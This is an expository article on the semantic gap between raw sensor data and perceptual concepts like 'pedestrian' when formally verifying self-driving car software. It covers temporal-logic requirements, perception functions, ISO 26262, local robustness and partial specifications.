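# The Semantic Gap Between Sensor Data and Perceptual Concepts in Formal Verification

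## What a formal specification needs and what sensors supply

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to establish that a computer system meets a requirement. Chip designers use it routinely, and programmers use it to find bugs and security holes. The requirement must be written as a formal specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do, because nobody can check a proof against anything vaguer. For self-driving cars and robots, the requirements people care about contain words such as "pedestrian", "stop sign" and "obstacle". These words stand for perceptual concepts, which are categories that people apply by looking. The machines receive numbers from cameras and other sensors, and no one has written a formula over those numbers that picks out pedestrians and that a person could read and check. In formal verification, the semantic gap is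 the absence of such a formula.

### Three inputs and an answer

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, S; a model of its environment, E; and the property to verify, Φ. The procedure outputs "yes" if S satisfies Φ in E and "no" otherwise. A "no" typically comes with a counterexample, or error trace, showing a run of the system that violates Φ. Some tools also provide a proof or certificate for a "yes".

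For a car with automatic emergency braking, S would contain the braking software and a model of how the car slows down, E would cover the road and whatever moves on it, and Φ would be the rule for when to brake. The answer applies only to these models, so if E contains no cyclists, a "yes" holds only for roads without cyclists.

In the field's classic successes, S is a C program or a circuit, and engineers know exactly where it meets its environment. A device driver, for instance, interacts with the rest of the computer through a fixed interface. Engineers don't need to predict how the environment will behave, because they can model it as a process that may do anything within certain constraints, including things the real environment never does. If Φ holds even then, it holds in practice. Seshia and colleagues doubt that this approach works for a car in rush-hour traffic. It may be impossible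 even to list the variables that E should contain, and an environment free to do almost anything produces so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless. Both problems concern E, and even a perfect model of traffic would not specify what the words in Φ mean.

### Predicates, interpretations and a requirement about braking

A predicate is an expression such as Ped(x) that is true or false of whatever x stands for. It has a truth value only under an interpretation, which fixes the things that the predicate applies to. The formula "everything that is P is also Q" is true if P means "square" and Q means "rectangle", and false if the meanings are swapped. The rules of proof do not depend on the interpretation, so an engineer could replace Ped by P17 throughout a specification and every proof would still be valid.

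Requirements for driving also involve time. Linear temporal logic, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for the verification of programs, has operators for it. In this logic the requirement "always, if a pedestrian is ahead, brake" becomes:

G(Ped → Brake)

Ped, without the x, is shorthand for "there is some x ahead of the car such that Ped(x)", and it is true or false at each step of time. Brake is true at the steps at which the car brakes. The arrow means "if … then", and Ped → Brake is false in one case only, when Ped is true and Brake is false. (So a car that brakes on an empty road does not violate the requirement, and neither does one that never moves off with its brakes on. Ruling those out takes further requirements.) G stands for "globally": whatever follows it in the brackets must hold now and at every later step. Here is a short run of a car:

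| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ped | false | false | true | true | false |
| Brake | false | true | true | false | false |
| Ped → Brake | true | true | true | false | true |

At step 3 a pedestrian is ahead and the car does not brake, so the run is a counterexample to G(Ped → Brake), whatever happens later. This formula is a safety property, which means that every violation shows up after finitely many steps. A more realistic version would allow for reaction time, for example by writing G(Ped → X Brake), where X means "at the next step", and would state how far away a pedestrian can be and still count as ahead. These refinements change the timing and the geometry but leave Ped unchanged.

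For ordinary software, a requirement might be that a sorting program's output list is sorted. If the list has n entries a[1] to a[n], this means that a[i] ≤ a[i+1] for every i from 1 to n − 1. Each term refers to something the program holds in memory or to a comparison that a processor can carry out, so anyone can check that the formula is true of the list 1, 2, 5. But a program that always returned an empty list would also pass, so the engineer has to add that the output contains exactly the items of the input. Seshia and colleagues note that good specifications are hard to write even where verification has done well. In the sorting example, though, the added requirement still refers only to lists and their entries, and the meaning of those terms is clear.

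Brake is like "sorted" in this respect. An engineer can define it as "the commanded deceleration is at least 3 metres per second squared", which compares a number in the car's software with a constant. Much of safe driving can be defined in the same way. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which sets out mathematical rules for keeping a safe distance, uses the textbook formula for braking distance, v²/2a. By this formula, a car travelling at 30 metres per second that brakes at 10 metres per second squared needs 45 metres to stop. Given the positions and speeds of the other road users, such rules are ordinary formulas. Ped is different because it applies to people on the road, whereas the car's memory holds sensor readings.

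### The numbers that sensors deliver

Raw input means those readings before any software has interpreted them. A colour image from a camera is an array of pixels, each with three numbers for the brightness of red, green and blue, commonly whole numbers from 0 to 255. An image 1,000 pixels wide and 600 high contains 1.8 million numbers. There are 256 to the power of 1,800,000 possible images of that size, a figure with more than four million digits. The camera delivers a new image many times a second.

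A lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses it sends out. One scan is a set of points, each with three coordinates and usually the strength of the reflection. A rotating lidar on a car may return about 100,000 points per revolution and turn ten times a second. The points have no meaningful order, and their number varies from scan to scan because some pulses never return.

Only a small part of this data concerns any one pedestrian. Suppose a person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide stands 50 metres ahead. With a lens whose focal length equals 1,000 pixel widths, the person covers a patch about 34 pixels high and 10 wide, or about 340 of the 600,000 pixels. With laser beams 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees vertically, the lidar places about 15 points on the body. If the person takes two steps to the left, they cover a different set of pixels, and if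 the sun goes behind a cloud, the values of nearly all the pixels in the image change.

Logic allows requirements over raw input. "The pixel in row 300, column 500 has a red value above 200" is as precise as "the list is sorted", and a verifier can work with it, but it is not a requirement that anyone has for a car. Specifying G(Ped → Brake) over raw input would require a formula for Ped that is true of exactly the arrays and point sets that come from a scene with a pedestrian ahead.

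### The perception function

Cars can respond to pedestrians because they have a perception function, which maps raw input to a description of the scene. It is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights adjusted by training on examples. We can write the function as f: X → Y, where X is the set of possible raw inputs and Y the set of possible descriptions. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* defines what it calls a sensing system in this form. There, the input also includes map data, and the description lists lanes, speed limits, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians (each with a bounding box, a speed and an acceleration), and other obstacles, such as an animal or a mattress fallen from a truck. A separate function, the driving policy, maps the description to a command for acceleration and steering.

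The perception function sits between the sensors and the planner. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, divide an automated driving system into sensing, understanding, decision and action, and the perception function performs most of the understanding. This division is a design choice, and some developers have begun to move away from it. According to Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, most deployed vehicles still have separate modules for perception and planning, but designs that train the whole chain together are emerging at companies such as Tesla and Wayve. In some end-to-end designs, the intermediate stages pass on only latent representations, which are arrays of numbers with no assigned meaning, so the system may contain no variable for "pedestrian".

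Where that variable exists, Ped can be defined as true whenever the perception function reports a pedestrian. This is a legitimate interpretation, and it makes G(Ped → Brake) a requirement over the program's own data, like the one for sorting. But it differs from requiring the car to brake whenever a pedestrian is actually present. Burton and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a network assigns an 83% probability to a pedestrian in one video frame. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it gives the same object a 26% probability of being a person and 67% of being a road sign. If the software reports a pedestrian at 50% or more, Ped is true in the first frame and false in the second. A car that releases its brakes in the second frame then satisfies the formula while it rolls toward someone, and a verifier could correctly prove the property for such a car.

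The definition of f specifies only the types of its input and output, so a function that reported an empty road for every input would satisfy it. Judging whether f is correct requires comparing its output with the scene itself. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* does this when it sorts sensing errors into missed objects, "ghost" objects that are not there, wrong measurements of position or speed, and wrong meanings, such as the wrong colour for a traffic light. Each kind of error is a mismatch between f(x) and the true state of the world. A tester can find these mismatches one at a time by having people label recorded scenes. But a proof that covers every input would need the true state as a function of the input, or at least a formal condition relating the two.

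### Three meanings of "semantic gap"

The phrase "semantic gap" is older than self-driving cars, and authors use it for different things. In *Content-Based Image Retrieval at the End of the Early Years* (2000), Smeulders, Worring and colleagues reviewed some 200 works on searching picture collections by visual content. They used the phrase for the mismatch between what a program can compute from a picture and what the picture means to the person searching on that occasion. Someone searching for pictures of a certain kind of object wants pictures with similar meaning, but the database can offer only similar colour, texture and shape. They observed that the gap is narrower where the pictures vary little and predictably, as with frontal views of faces against a clear background, and wide for something like the images on the internet. In how much they vary, street scenes are surely closer to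 internet images.

Smeulders and colleagues distinguished the semantic gap from what they called the sensory gap, the difference between an object in the world and the information in a recording of it. Different three-dimensional objects can produce identical two-dimensional images. If a person and a life-size photograph of that person yield the same array of pixels, no formula over that array can distinguish them. More sensors or more frames may help. For example, a lidar will often register the photograph as flat. The semantic gap remains even when the recording contains all the necessary information.

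In safety engineering, "semantic gap" has a broader meaning. *How to Reach Complete Safety Requirement Refinement for Autonomous Vehicles* applies the term to refining safety requirements under ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. According to the paper, the gap grows because the definition of the driving task is partly implicit. The paper proposes using more, smaller refinement steps. Burton and colleagues define the gap as the difference between the functions designers intend a system to have and the functions they specify. They attribute it to an unpredictable environment, an unpredictable system, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. *Safe AI* (2022) defines the gap in much the same way and stresses that some of these decisions used to rest on human intuition or ethical judgement, which no one can specify. Ullrich and colleagues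 define it slightly differently, as the discrepancy between implied and realised functionality, so a vehicle with a flawless specification but a faulty implementation has a gap under their definition but not under Burton's. Their examples include automated vehicles that got stuck in wet concrete or failed to make way for an ambulance.

Many gaps in this engineering sense have nothing to do with perception. A specification that omits ambulances is incomplete, but engineers can add a rule about them. Formal verification is concerned with a narrower kind of gap, which is harder to close by adding rules because each new rule introduces a new word, such as "ambulance", with no formula connecting it to the raw input.

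Woodlief's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Bridging the Semantic Gap between Autonomous Vehicle Requirements and Complex Sensor Data*, comes close to this narrower sense. It treats the perception component's internal representation of the world as the language in which engineers write requirements. If the representation records traffic signs and the vehicle's speed, engineers can formally express the rule that a car must stop at stop signs. Woodlief finds existing representations inaccurate or incomplete for this purpose and proposes using scene graphs instead, which record the objects in a scene and the relations between them. He also proposes new ways of testing the components that produce the representations. With a good scene graph, a monitor can check the stop-sign rule while the car drives, but the check starts from the graph, and a perception function supplied its "stop sign" node.

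## Why no one can write "is a pedestrian" as a formula over pixels

Papers on neural-network verification often take only a sentence to dismiss the idea of defining a perceptual concept over pixels. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) calls it "practically impossible" to express "road strongly bends to the right" as constraints on an image. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues consider it "very hard, if not impossible" to write a formal specification for a task that mimics human perception. In *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) call it "apparent", without offering proof, that nobody can specify correct pedestrian classification in a form that verification tools can use. "Impossible" is a stronger claim than "very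 hard", and deciding which is true requires examining the arguments behind them.

### The argument, premise by premise

Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. A specification must state what counts as correct without relying on the system under verification, and people must be able to judge whether it states the right thing.
2. A specification of pedestrian detection over pixels needs a condition on pixel values that every image of a pedestrian meets and no other image meets.
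3. No one can supply that condition.
4. A trained network does compute a condition on pixel values, but a specification copied from the network would violate premise 1.

If all four are true, no one can write a specification of pedestrian detection over pixels.

The standard form of the verification problem shows why premise 1 matters. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026), a specification for a network N is a pair of predicates, P for inputs and Q for outputs. The verifier checks whether Q(N(x)) holds for every input x that satisfies P. For a pedestrian detector, P(x) would mean that image x shows a pedestrian, and Q would mean that the output is "yes". An engineer who can't define P might use "N(x) = yes" in its place. The verifier would then have to prove that if N(x) = yes, then N(x) = yes, which is true of every network, including one with random weights.

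ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, shows why an independent standard is useful. Its designers had a table of scores for the possible manoeuvres, and *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes how engineers trained a neural network to approximate it. The table gave them something to compare the network against, and *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) reproduces a comparison in which the network has unsafe regions that the table lacks.

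Premise 2 describes what a complete specification would look like. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, treat pedestrian detection as a function from pixel arrays to "yes" or "no". A complete specification would have to give exactly one of these answers for each legal input. Constraints that leave some answers open are easier to write, and premise 2 does not apply to them. Salay and Czarnecki illustrate the difficulty with two partial conditions. Having two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and in a standing posture, is meant to be sufficient for being a pedestrian, but it isn't necessary, since a person in a wheelchair doesn't meet it. Being less than 8 feet tall is meant to be necessary, but many things under 8 feet are not pedestrians. They claim only that each condition holds with high likelihood.

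Both conditions describe bodies, and both are hard to turn into conditions on pixels. With the lens from the earlier example, which has a focal length of 1,000 pixel widths, an object h metres tall at a distance of d metres is 1,000 × h/d pixels tall in the image. The height limit of eight feet, or 2.44 metres, therefore comes to 244 pixels at 10 metres. But a child one metre tall who stands 4 metres away is 250 pixels tall in the image, so a fixed limit of 244 pixels would exclude the child. To apply the height limit correctly, the formula would have to identify which pixels belong to the child and use the image to calculate how far away the child is.

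The evidence for premise 3 is that people who need such conditions work without them. In *CAMUS* (2019), Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues write the verification problem for camera images with question marks in place of the input set and the property. They state that "there exists no exact characterization of what a pedestrian is or looks like", and expect any handmade one to be tedious to build and still incomplete. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) starts from a requirement in words, that the controller predict a right turn whenever the image indicates one. Its specification format lets engineers set upper and lower bounds on each input number. The verification runs on a network whose inputs are a few learned variables. Another network generates the images from those variables, so no one has to say what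 a right turn looks like in pixels.

One could also try to define pedestrians by example. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), even the set of realistic inputs usually has no precise mathematical definition, and the most common approach approximates it by small regions around the training examples. The same method would give a formula for Ped, under which x shows a pedestrian if x lies within some small distance of an image that people have labelled "pedestrian". This is a condition on pixels, but it defines pedestrians very poorly. In one result that Girard-Satabin and colleagues cite, for small colour photographs, the distance is 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.5 brightness steps out of 255. If the person in a labelled image takes two steps to the left, some pixels change by far more than that, and the new image falls outside the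 region. Widening the regions enough to include it would also include images without the person, since deleting the figure changes about as many pixels as moving it.

A training set alone cannot replace a specification either. Salay and Czarnecki point out that a training set is necessarily incomplete and may not represent the inputs a car will meet, whereas a specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases. They also estimate how the lack of a specification limits the use of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard. Even if people can interpret the software, only about half of the standard's verification and testing methods still apply, weighted by how strongly the standard recommends each one.

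### Three readings of "cannot write"

Premise 3 is false if it means that no formula exists. A digital image has finitely many possible values, so any fixed labelling of images can be written as a formula that lists the images with a given label. Serrano and colleagues ran their experiments on images of 16 by 16 pixels. With 256 grey levels, there are 256^256 such images, or about 10^616. If each were labelled "yes" or "no", the formula would list the "yes" images in the form "pixel 1 is 0 and pixel 2 is 17 and …, or pixel 1 is 0 and pixel 2 is 18 and …", and it would be true of exactly those images.

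No one could write this list. In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) consider greyscale images of a million pixels. An arbitrary rule for telling cats from dogs in these images would be a list of 256^1,000,000 probabilities, far more than the universe's roughly 10^78 atoms. Even the 16 by 16 images outnumber the atoms by a factor of more than 10^500. The list still exists in the mathematical sense.

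Every formula for Ped could be that long, because for most labellings every formula is. There are 2^(256^256) ways to label the small images "yes" or "no", and formulas that take up k bits can express at most 2^k of them, so k must be at least 256^256 to have a formula for every labelling. Lin and colleagues make the same point about yes-or-no functions of n bits. A generic function takes 2^n bits to describe, which is more than the number of atoms in the universe once n exceeds 260.

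But we can't draw conclusions about any particular labelling from this counting argument, and the labels people give to images are far from arbitrary. For example, shifting a figure by one pixel rarely changes its label. Lin and colleagues attribute the success of neural networks to such regularities, including symmetry and locality, and note that networks with only thousands or millions of parameters classify images quite well. So some formulas of manageable length closely approximate the human labels.

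A trained network really is such a formula. Many networks are built from units called ReLUs (rectified linear units), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver for linear arithmetic with ReLU constraints, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) describes how the method encodes a network as a conjunction of linear formulas and such constraints. Take a unit that reads two pixels, p and q:

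b = 0.8p − 0.5q − 20, and either (b ≥ 0 and c = b) or (b < 0 and c = 0)

Here c is the unit's output. If p = 100 and q = 40, then b = 40 and c = 40. If p = 20 and q = 40, then b = −24 and c = 0. If we join the lines for all the units with "and", then add the condition that the score for "pedestrian" is higher than every other score, we get a formula over pixel values that is true of exactly the images the network labels "pedestrian". The networks that *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) evaluates have six hidden layers of 50 units, so each network needs 300 of these lines. Perception networks are much larger, with millions or billions of parameters according to *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), but a program could still print the formula.

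Nobody can tell whether the printout is right by reading it. In the sorting example, a reader can see that a[i] ≤ a[i+1] means what "sorted" means. A reader of the network's formula can check the arithmetic of each line, but no line corresponds to anything they know about pedestrians. The only way to validate the formula is to try it on labelled images, and engineers can already do that with the network itself. This is the point of premise 4. A formula copied from a second network, trained on other data, could at least give different results from the first, but it would be just as unreadable.

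Premise 3 is therefore defensible only if it means that there is no formula for Ped that a person could write and validate. There is an objection based on ACAS Xu. Engineers accepted its score table, which was far too large to read entry by entry, because it came from an optimisation whose assumptions people can examine. Perhaps people could validate a long formula for Ped in the same way, by examining the procedure that generates it.

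The most promising candidate runs from the scene to the image. Seshia and colleagues use "rendering" for the step from a description of a scene, s, to the raw input that it produces, R(s). Given a definition of R and a definition of pedestrians in terms of scenes, one could write:

Ped(x) if and only if there is a scene s such that s contains a visible pedestrian and R(s) = x

Lin and colleagues give a reason for optimism about this direction. The probability of an image given a category often follows from a physical law or a simple generative model, and it tends to be simpler than the probability of a category given an image. But the formula requires a faithful R, and *Scenario-based Compositional Verification* notes that realistic sensors are hard to model, especially under environmental disturbances. It also requires a definition of "pedestrian" for scenes, which would have to cover people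 in wheelchairs, in costumes or half hidden by parked cars. *CAMUS* avoids both problems with a simulator, whose settings determine where the pedestrians are, and Serrano and colleagues train a network to serve as R. The proofs then apply to the simulator's pedestrians or the network's images. The claim that no one can write the formula is therefore defensible only as a claim about what people can do at present, and a good enough model of cameras and bodies would count against it.

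Some philosophical arguments support a much stronger claim, that nothing determines which formula is right. Two engineers could write formulas that give the same answer for every image anyone has labelled but different answers for a man sitting on a stopped bicycle with one foot on the kerb. If nothing about the word "pedestrian" settles the case, neither formula is the correct specification, and a longer list or a better camera model wouldn't help. The difficulty of writing a formula does not establish this claim. The list for 16 by 16 images was impossible to write, but the labels determined what belonged on it. The stronger claim requires showing both that the way people use the word leaves some labels open, for instance because the word is vague, and that no one may settle them by decree. The second part is doubtful for engineering, since a manufacturer can decide to count everyone on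 a stopped bicycle as a pedestrian. Even with a few open cases, the vast majority of street images would have a clear answer.

### Would a formula make machine learning unnecessary?

In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) consider a car that must slow down when a stop sign appears in front of it. A specification over pixels would have to capture the position, shape and orientation of all possible stop signs, which they call "extremely difficult, if not impossible". They add that if people could do it, machine learning would be unnecessary, because one could implement a detector directly from the specification. *CAMUS* similarly notes that anyone who could retrieve the number and location of pedestrians from an image without mistake would already have solved the original problem. Salay and Czarnecki advise that if engineers can specify a safety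 requirement completely, they should program it and not use machine learning.

The argument for impossibility is that a formula for stop signs would give us a detector, which would make machine learning unnecessary. Since machine learning is necessary, there can be no such formula.

The step from formula to detector is sound for the simple formulas that most network verifiers accept, which combine arithmetic comparisons with "and", "or" and "not", because one can put in the pixel values and compute whether the formula is true. Software engineers have long disagreed about whether specifications should be executable in this way. *Executable Specifications* argues that they should, against Hayes and Jones, who worried more about the expressive power of specification languages. Formulas containing "there is" illustrate the disagreement, because they can be precise but impractical to evaluate.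 "There is a whole number between 1 and k that divides n" is precise, yet no one knows a fast way to evaluate it on an ordinary computer when n has a thousand digits and k is also very large. The rendering formula for Ped has the same form. Even with a perfect R, a car could not search through all possible scenes in the time between two camera frames, and its makers might well train a network to guess the answer.

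ACAS Xu is a counterexample to the idea that engineers with a complete specification would have no use for learning. The engineers had the whole lookup table but trained a network anyway, because the table was too large for existing avionics. A defender of the argument can reply that learning was convenient here but not strictly necessary. That seems correct, since there are other ways to compress a table. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* pursues one based on a compact representation of yes-or-no functions. But the defender must then use "necessary" in the same strict sense in the last step of the argument, and claim that no one could ever build a stop-sign detector without machine learning.

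The evidence shows that engineers use learning for these tasks because they have found nothing else that works as well, not that a formula is impossible. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) calls it "a virtue" of deep neural networks that they need no explicit specification, which suits them to problems that people cannot specify in detail. This explains why engineers chose networks, but it assumes that the specification is missing. The argument by Xie and colleagues is therefore best read as a report that no one has succeeded, together with a reason to take the failure seriously. A readable formula for pedestrians that a car could evaluate quickly would be worth a lot of money as a detector, even apart from its use in verification, so if one were easy to find, someone would probably be selling it.

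### Posters and mannequins

The only impossibility proof in this area rests on the sensory gap. If a person and a life-size photograph of that person produce the same pixel array x, any formula over pixels, handwritten or learned, gives both scenes the same label and is therefore wrong about one of them. A single image doesn't always determine whether the scene contains a pedestrian.

The list of labelled images was correct only because it took the labels as given. Someone who labels x has to choose between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" without knowing which scene it came from. One solution is to settle for a formula that is true of the images in which a careful observer would see a pedestrian. A car that used this formula would brake for the photograph, which is usually a tolerable mistake. More dangerously, it could miss a person in dark clothes on an unlit road, who can produce the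 same nearly black pixels as the empty road, so that a careful observer would see nobody there.

Mannequins are a problem for a definition of "pedestrian" even when it applies to physical objects rather than images. A standing mannequin has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected, so it meets the condition that Salay and Czarnecki gave as sufficient for being a pedestrian. They suggest using context to handle such cases, since a figure in a shop window may be a mannequin. That rule requires describing more of the situation, including the shop window, which is another perceptual concept.

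Two scenes are indistinguishable only if every sensor gives the same readings for both, so adding a sensor can separate scenes that looked alike without making any others indistinguishable, provided the formula has access to all the readings. Lidar is better at telling a photograph from a person at close range. At 50 metres, the 15 or so points from the earlier example may be too few to tell a body from a flat board, but at 10 metres there are more than 300. Lidar helps little with a mannequin, which has the shape of a person. A thermal camera would often pick out an unheated mannequin, though less reliably if thick clothing hides the skin of the people around it. Video helps when people move, but someone waiting at the kerb may stand still for the two seconds available for the decision, and a mannequin on a delivery trolley also moves.

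With enough sensors and a short time to observe, the pairs of scenes that a car cannot tell apart may become rare on ordinary roads, but the formula for Ped doesn't get any easier to write. Ten colour images and one lidar scan contain about 18.3 million numbers, compared with 1.8 million for a single image, and the formula has to specify which combinations of these numbers come from a scene with a pedestrian.

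## How verified-AI research states the problem and what it proposes instead

Engineers of driver assistance systems encountered the lack of a formula linking sensor data to perceptual concepts before formal verification researchers wrote much about it. Their safety standard, ISO 26262, appeared in November 2011 and covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software. *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, 2012) pointed out that a car can also cause an accident while every part works as specified, because the specification rests on an inadequate model of the world.

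### Insufficient models

Spanfelner and colleagues first give the example of an airbag, which should open in an accident. Engineers turn this goal into a requirement by equating an accident with an acceleration above some threshold in a certain direction. In a case that Germany's Federal Court decided in 2009, a pothole produced such an acceleration, the airbag opened, and this led to an accident. The software had met its specification. Spanfelner and colleagues call such a model oversimplified because it puts two events that should be kept apart into the same class. They think engineers can usually accept this because the range of ambiguous accelerations is small and people can study it in advance.

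Object recognition is harder because its model is, in the paper's term, underspecified. Nobody can describe all objects and their classes, so engineers collect samples and fit a general-purpose function to them. The paper illustrates the risk with a straight line fitted to a few points from a sine curve. The line passes close to those points, but no straight line can follow the curve. Even thousands of hours of labeled driving video are only samples.

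This breaks the process that ISO 26262 prescribes, in which engineers refine a safety goal step by step into code and verify each step against the one before. A trained network leaves a gap between the safety goal and the software requirements. Tests can confirm that each artificial neuron does its arithmetic correctly, but they don't show whether the car brakes for the right things.

Spanfelner and colleagues propose measuring the remaining risk and accepting it if it is small enough. They describe an emergency brake that relies on radar. If the radar can't measure height, it may misclassify a drinks can or a gully cover as a car. Engineers could estimate how often a can lies at a critical angle and distance, or run the system on a large set of recordings and count its mistakes. Both methods give a failure rate with a level of confidence. The first also requires someone to have identified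 cans as a possible cause of error.

### The cost of a missing specification under ISO 26262

The estimate by Salay and Czarnecki that only about half of ISO 26262's verification and testing methods survive without a specification comes from a scoring exercise. The standard lists 83 software methods, such as inspections and kinds of unit test, and recommends them more or less strongly depending on how dangerous a failure would be. For each of the standard's four risk levels, they calculated the following score, once for verification methods and once for testing methods:

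S = Σ C(m)·R(m) / Σ R(m)

R(m) is 1 if the standard recommends method m and 2 if it highly recommends it. C(m) is 1 if engineers can still use the method and 0 if they can't. With three methods of weights 2, 1 and 1, of which only the first remains usable, the score would be 2/4, or 0.5. These are the averages over the four risk levels:

| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
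| Specification available, but people can't interpret the implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

A pedestrian detector built as a deep network has neither a specification nor an interpretable implementation. A method that is unusable without one of these can't become usable when the other is also missing, so the detector's scores are at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing. These scores don't measure how many faults each method would catch.

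Salay and Czarnecki suggested changing ISO 26262 to require the strongest partial specification engineers can write, together with requirements for the training and test data. ISO 21448, a companion standard then in preparation, covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, but they noted that it had no counterpart to ISO 26262's detailed requirements for software development. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is specifically about AI in road vehicles and covers the derivation of safety requirements for AI components and the quality and completeness of their data.

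### Local robustness

In the first version of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2016, Seshia and colleagues listed specification among five challenges in formal verification. They thought it might be impossible to specify a component whose task "involves a version of the Turing test", meaning it has to respond as a person would. Two years later, a survey by Seshia and colleagues, *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, found that surprisingly little had been written about specifications for neural networks, although interest in verifying them was growing. It collected the properties that researchers were checking at the time.

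Much of the work concerned local robustness. A network N is locally robust at an image x, within a distance ε, if

for every x′: dist(x′, x) ≤ ε ⇒ N(x′) = N(x)

The distance is often the largest change to any single pixel value. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, ε = 0.03 allows each value to change by up to about 7 of the 255 steps. The set of all images within ε of x is called a ball.

The formula needs no definition of "pedestrian" because it only compares the network's outputs with each other. But a network that labels a photograph of a pedestrian "road sign" passes if it also labels every other image in the ball "road sign", and a network that labels everything "road sign" is locally robust at every image. Engineers can exclude such cases by starting from an image that a person has labelled and requiring the network to give that label throughout the ball. They then assume that the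 person would give the same label to the other images in the ball, which nobody has looked at.

In 2025, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues measured how often this assumption fails in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*. They tested three networks that classify handwritten digits and three that classify small colour photographs, using 1,000 random images from each of the two datasets. They used α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, to look for a counterexample near each image, with ε at 0.03 for the photographs and at both 0.03 and 0.05 for the digits. They counted a counterexample as a false positive if an expert would accept the network's new label for the altered image. In one case, the network classified an altered image of a 0 as a 6, and the altered image also resembled a 6.

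There were too many counterexamples for people to check them all, so other classifiers voted on the labels, nine for the digits and thirteen for the photographs. A label counted as acceptable if roughly 30% of them chose it. Afzal and colleagues report false positive rates of 6.9% for digits and 1.95% for photographs, but these rates match only one network of each kind, at ε = 0.03. Together, all their published counts give 190 of 3,320 for digits (5.7%) and 75 of 2,231 for photographs (3.4%).

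They also checked the counterexamples for those two networks by eye. They counted 79 false positives among the 695 digit counterexamples, or 11.4%. (They report 12.86%, but their true positive rate of 88.63% agrees with 11.4%.) The vote had missed 44 of these 79. Among the 615 photograph counterexamples, they counted 35 false positives, or 5.7%.

Finally, they relaxed the property so that the network could give any label that the voting classifiers had accepted for the original image. For the digit network they had checked by eye, the false positive rate fell to 3.2%, but the verifier could prove robustness at only 307 images, up from 294. Most of the failures had been real mistakes by the network, so local robustness is useful for finding errors. It is less suitable as a definition of correctness, because a network that agreed with people about every image would still fail wherever a ball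 contains images that people label differently.

The 2018 survey includes a robustness property that does not rely on particular images and instead requires a network to give similar outputs for any two images closer than some bound β. If "similar" means "the same label", only a network that gives every image the same label can satisfy it. Changing one pixel value by one brightness step at a time can turn an image of a street with a pedestrian into an image of the same street without one. If β is larger than one step, each image in this sequence must get the same label as the one before, so the first and last images must too. The property therefore needs an exception for images near the border between two categories, and describing that border requires the missing definition of those categories.

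Seshia and colleagues prefer a version that compares scenes. If two scenes s and s′ are similar, the network's outputs for the rendered images R(s) and R(s′) should be similar too. This version is a better guide to what to test, because changes such as a different car colour or time of day matter more to a driver than scattered pixel noise. But the same argument applies, because a pedestrian can walk out of view in small steps that each leave the scene almost unchanged.

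### Partial specifications

A partial specification constrains every pair of input and output without fixing the output in every case. For a detector F that answers "yes" or "no" to an image I, Salay and Czarnecki use two forms:

Sufficient condition: C₁(I) ⇒ F(I) = yes

Necessary condition: F(I) = yes ⇒ C₂(I)

C₁ is the condition of having a standing body with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, and C₂ is the condition of being no taller than 8 feet. Suppose for now that a program could evaluate both. The detector must then answer "yes" to a standing adult who meets both conditions and "no" to a lamp post taller than 8 feet. It may answer either way for a traffic cone or a person in a wheelchair, since both meet C₂ but not C₁. A detector that misses everyone in a wheelchair can therefore satisfy the specification.

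The two conditions can also contradict each other. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, was 8 feet 11 inches tall. If he stood in front of the camera, C₁ would require the answer "yes" and C₂ would require "no", so no detector could satisfy both. Conditions that are very likely to hold can serve as a rule of thumb, but a single exception like this makes a specification unsatisfiable if it must hold for every input. The assumption that a program could evaluate C₁ is also doubtful, because "leg" and "torso" have no formula over pixels either.

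Invariants avoid words for body parts. An invariant is a change g to the input that should leave the answer the same:

F(g(I)) = F(I)

Salay and Czarnecki's example is a function that moves the contents of an image one pixel to the right. If the image is 1,000 pixels wide and black pixels fill the space on the left, the image is entirely black after 1,000 moves. An invariant that keeps the label the same after each move, for every image, therefore gives every image the same label as the black one, which makes the detector useless. Engineers can avoid this by applying the invariant only while the figure stays within the frame, but a formula for that restriction has to locate the figure.

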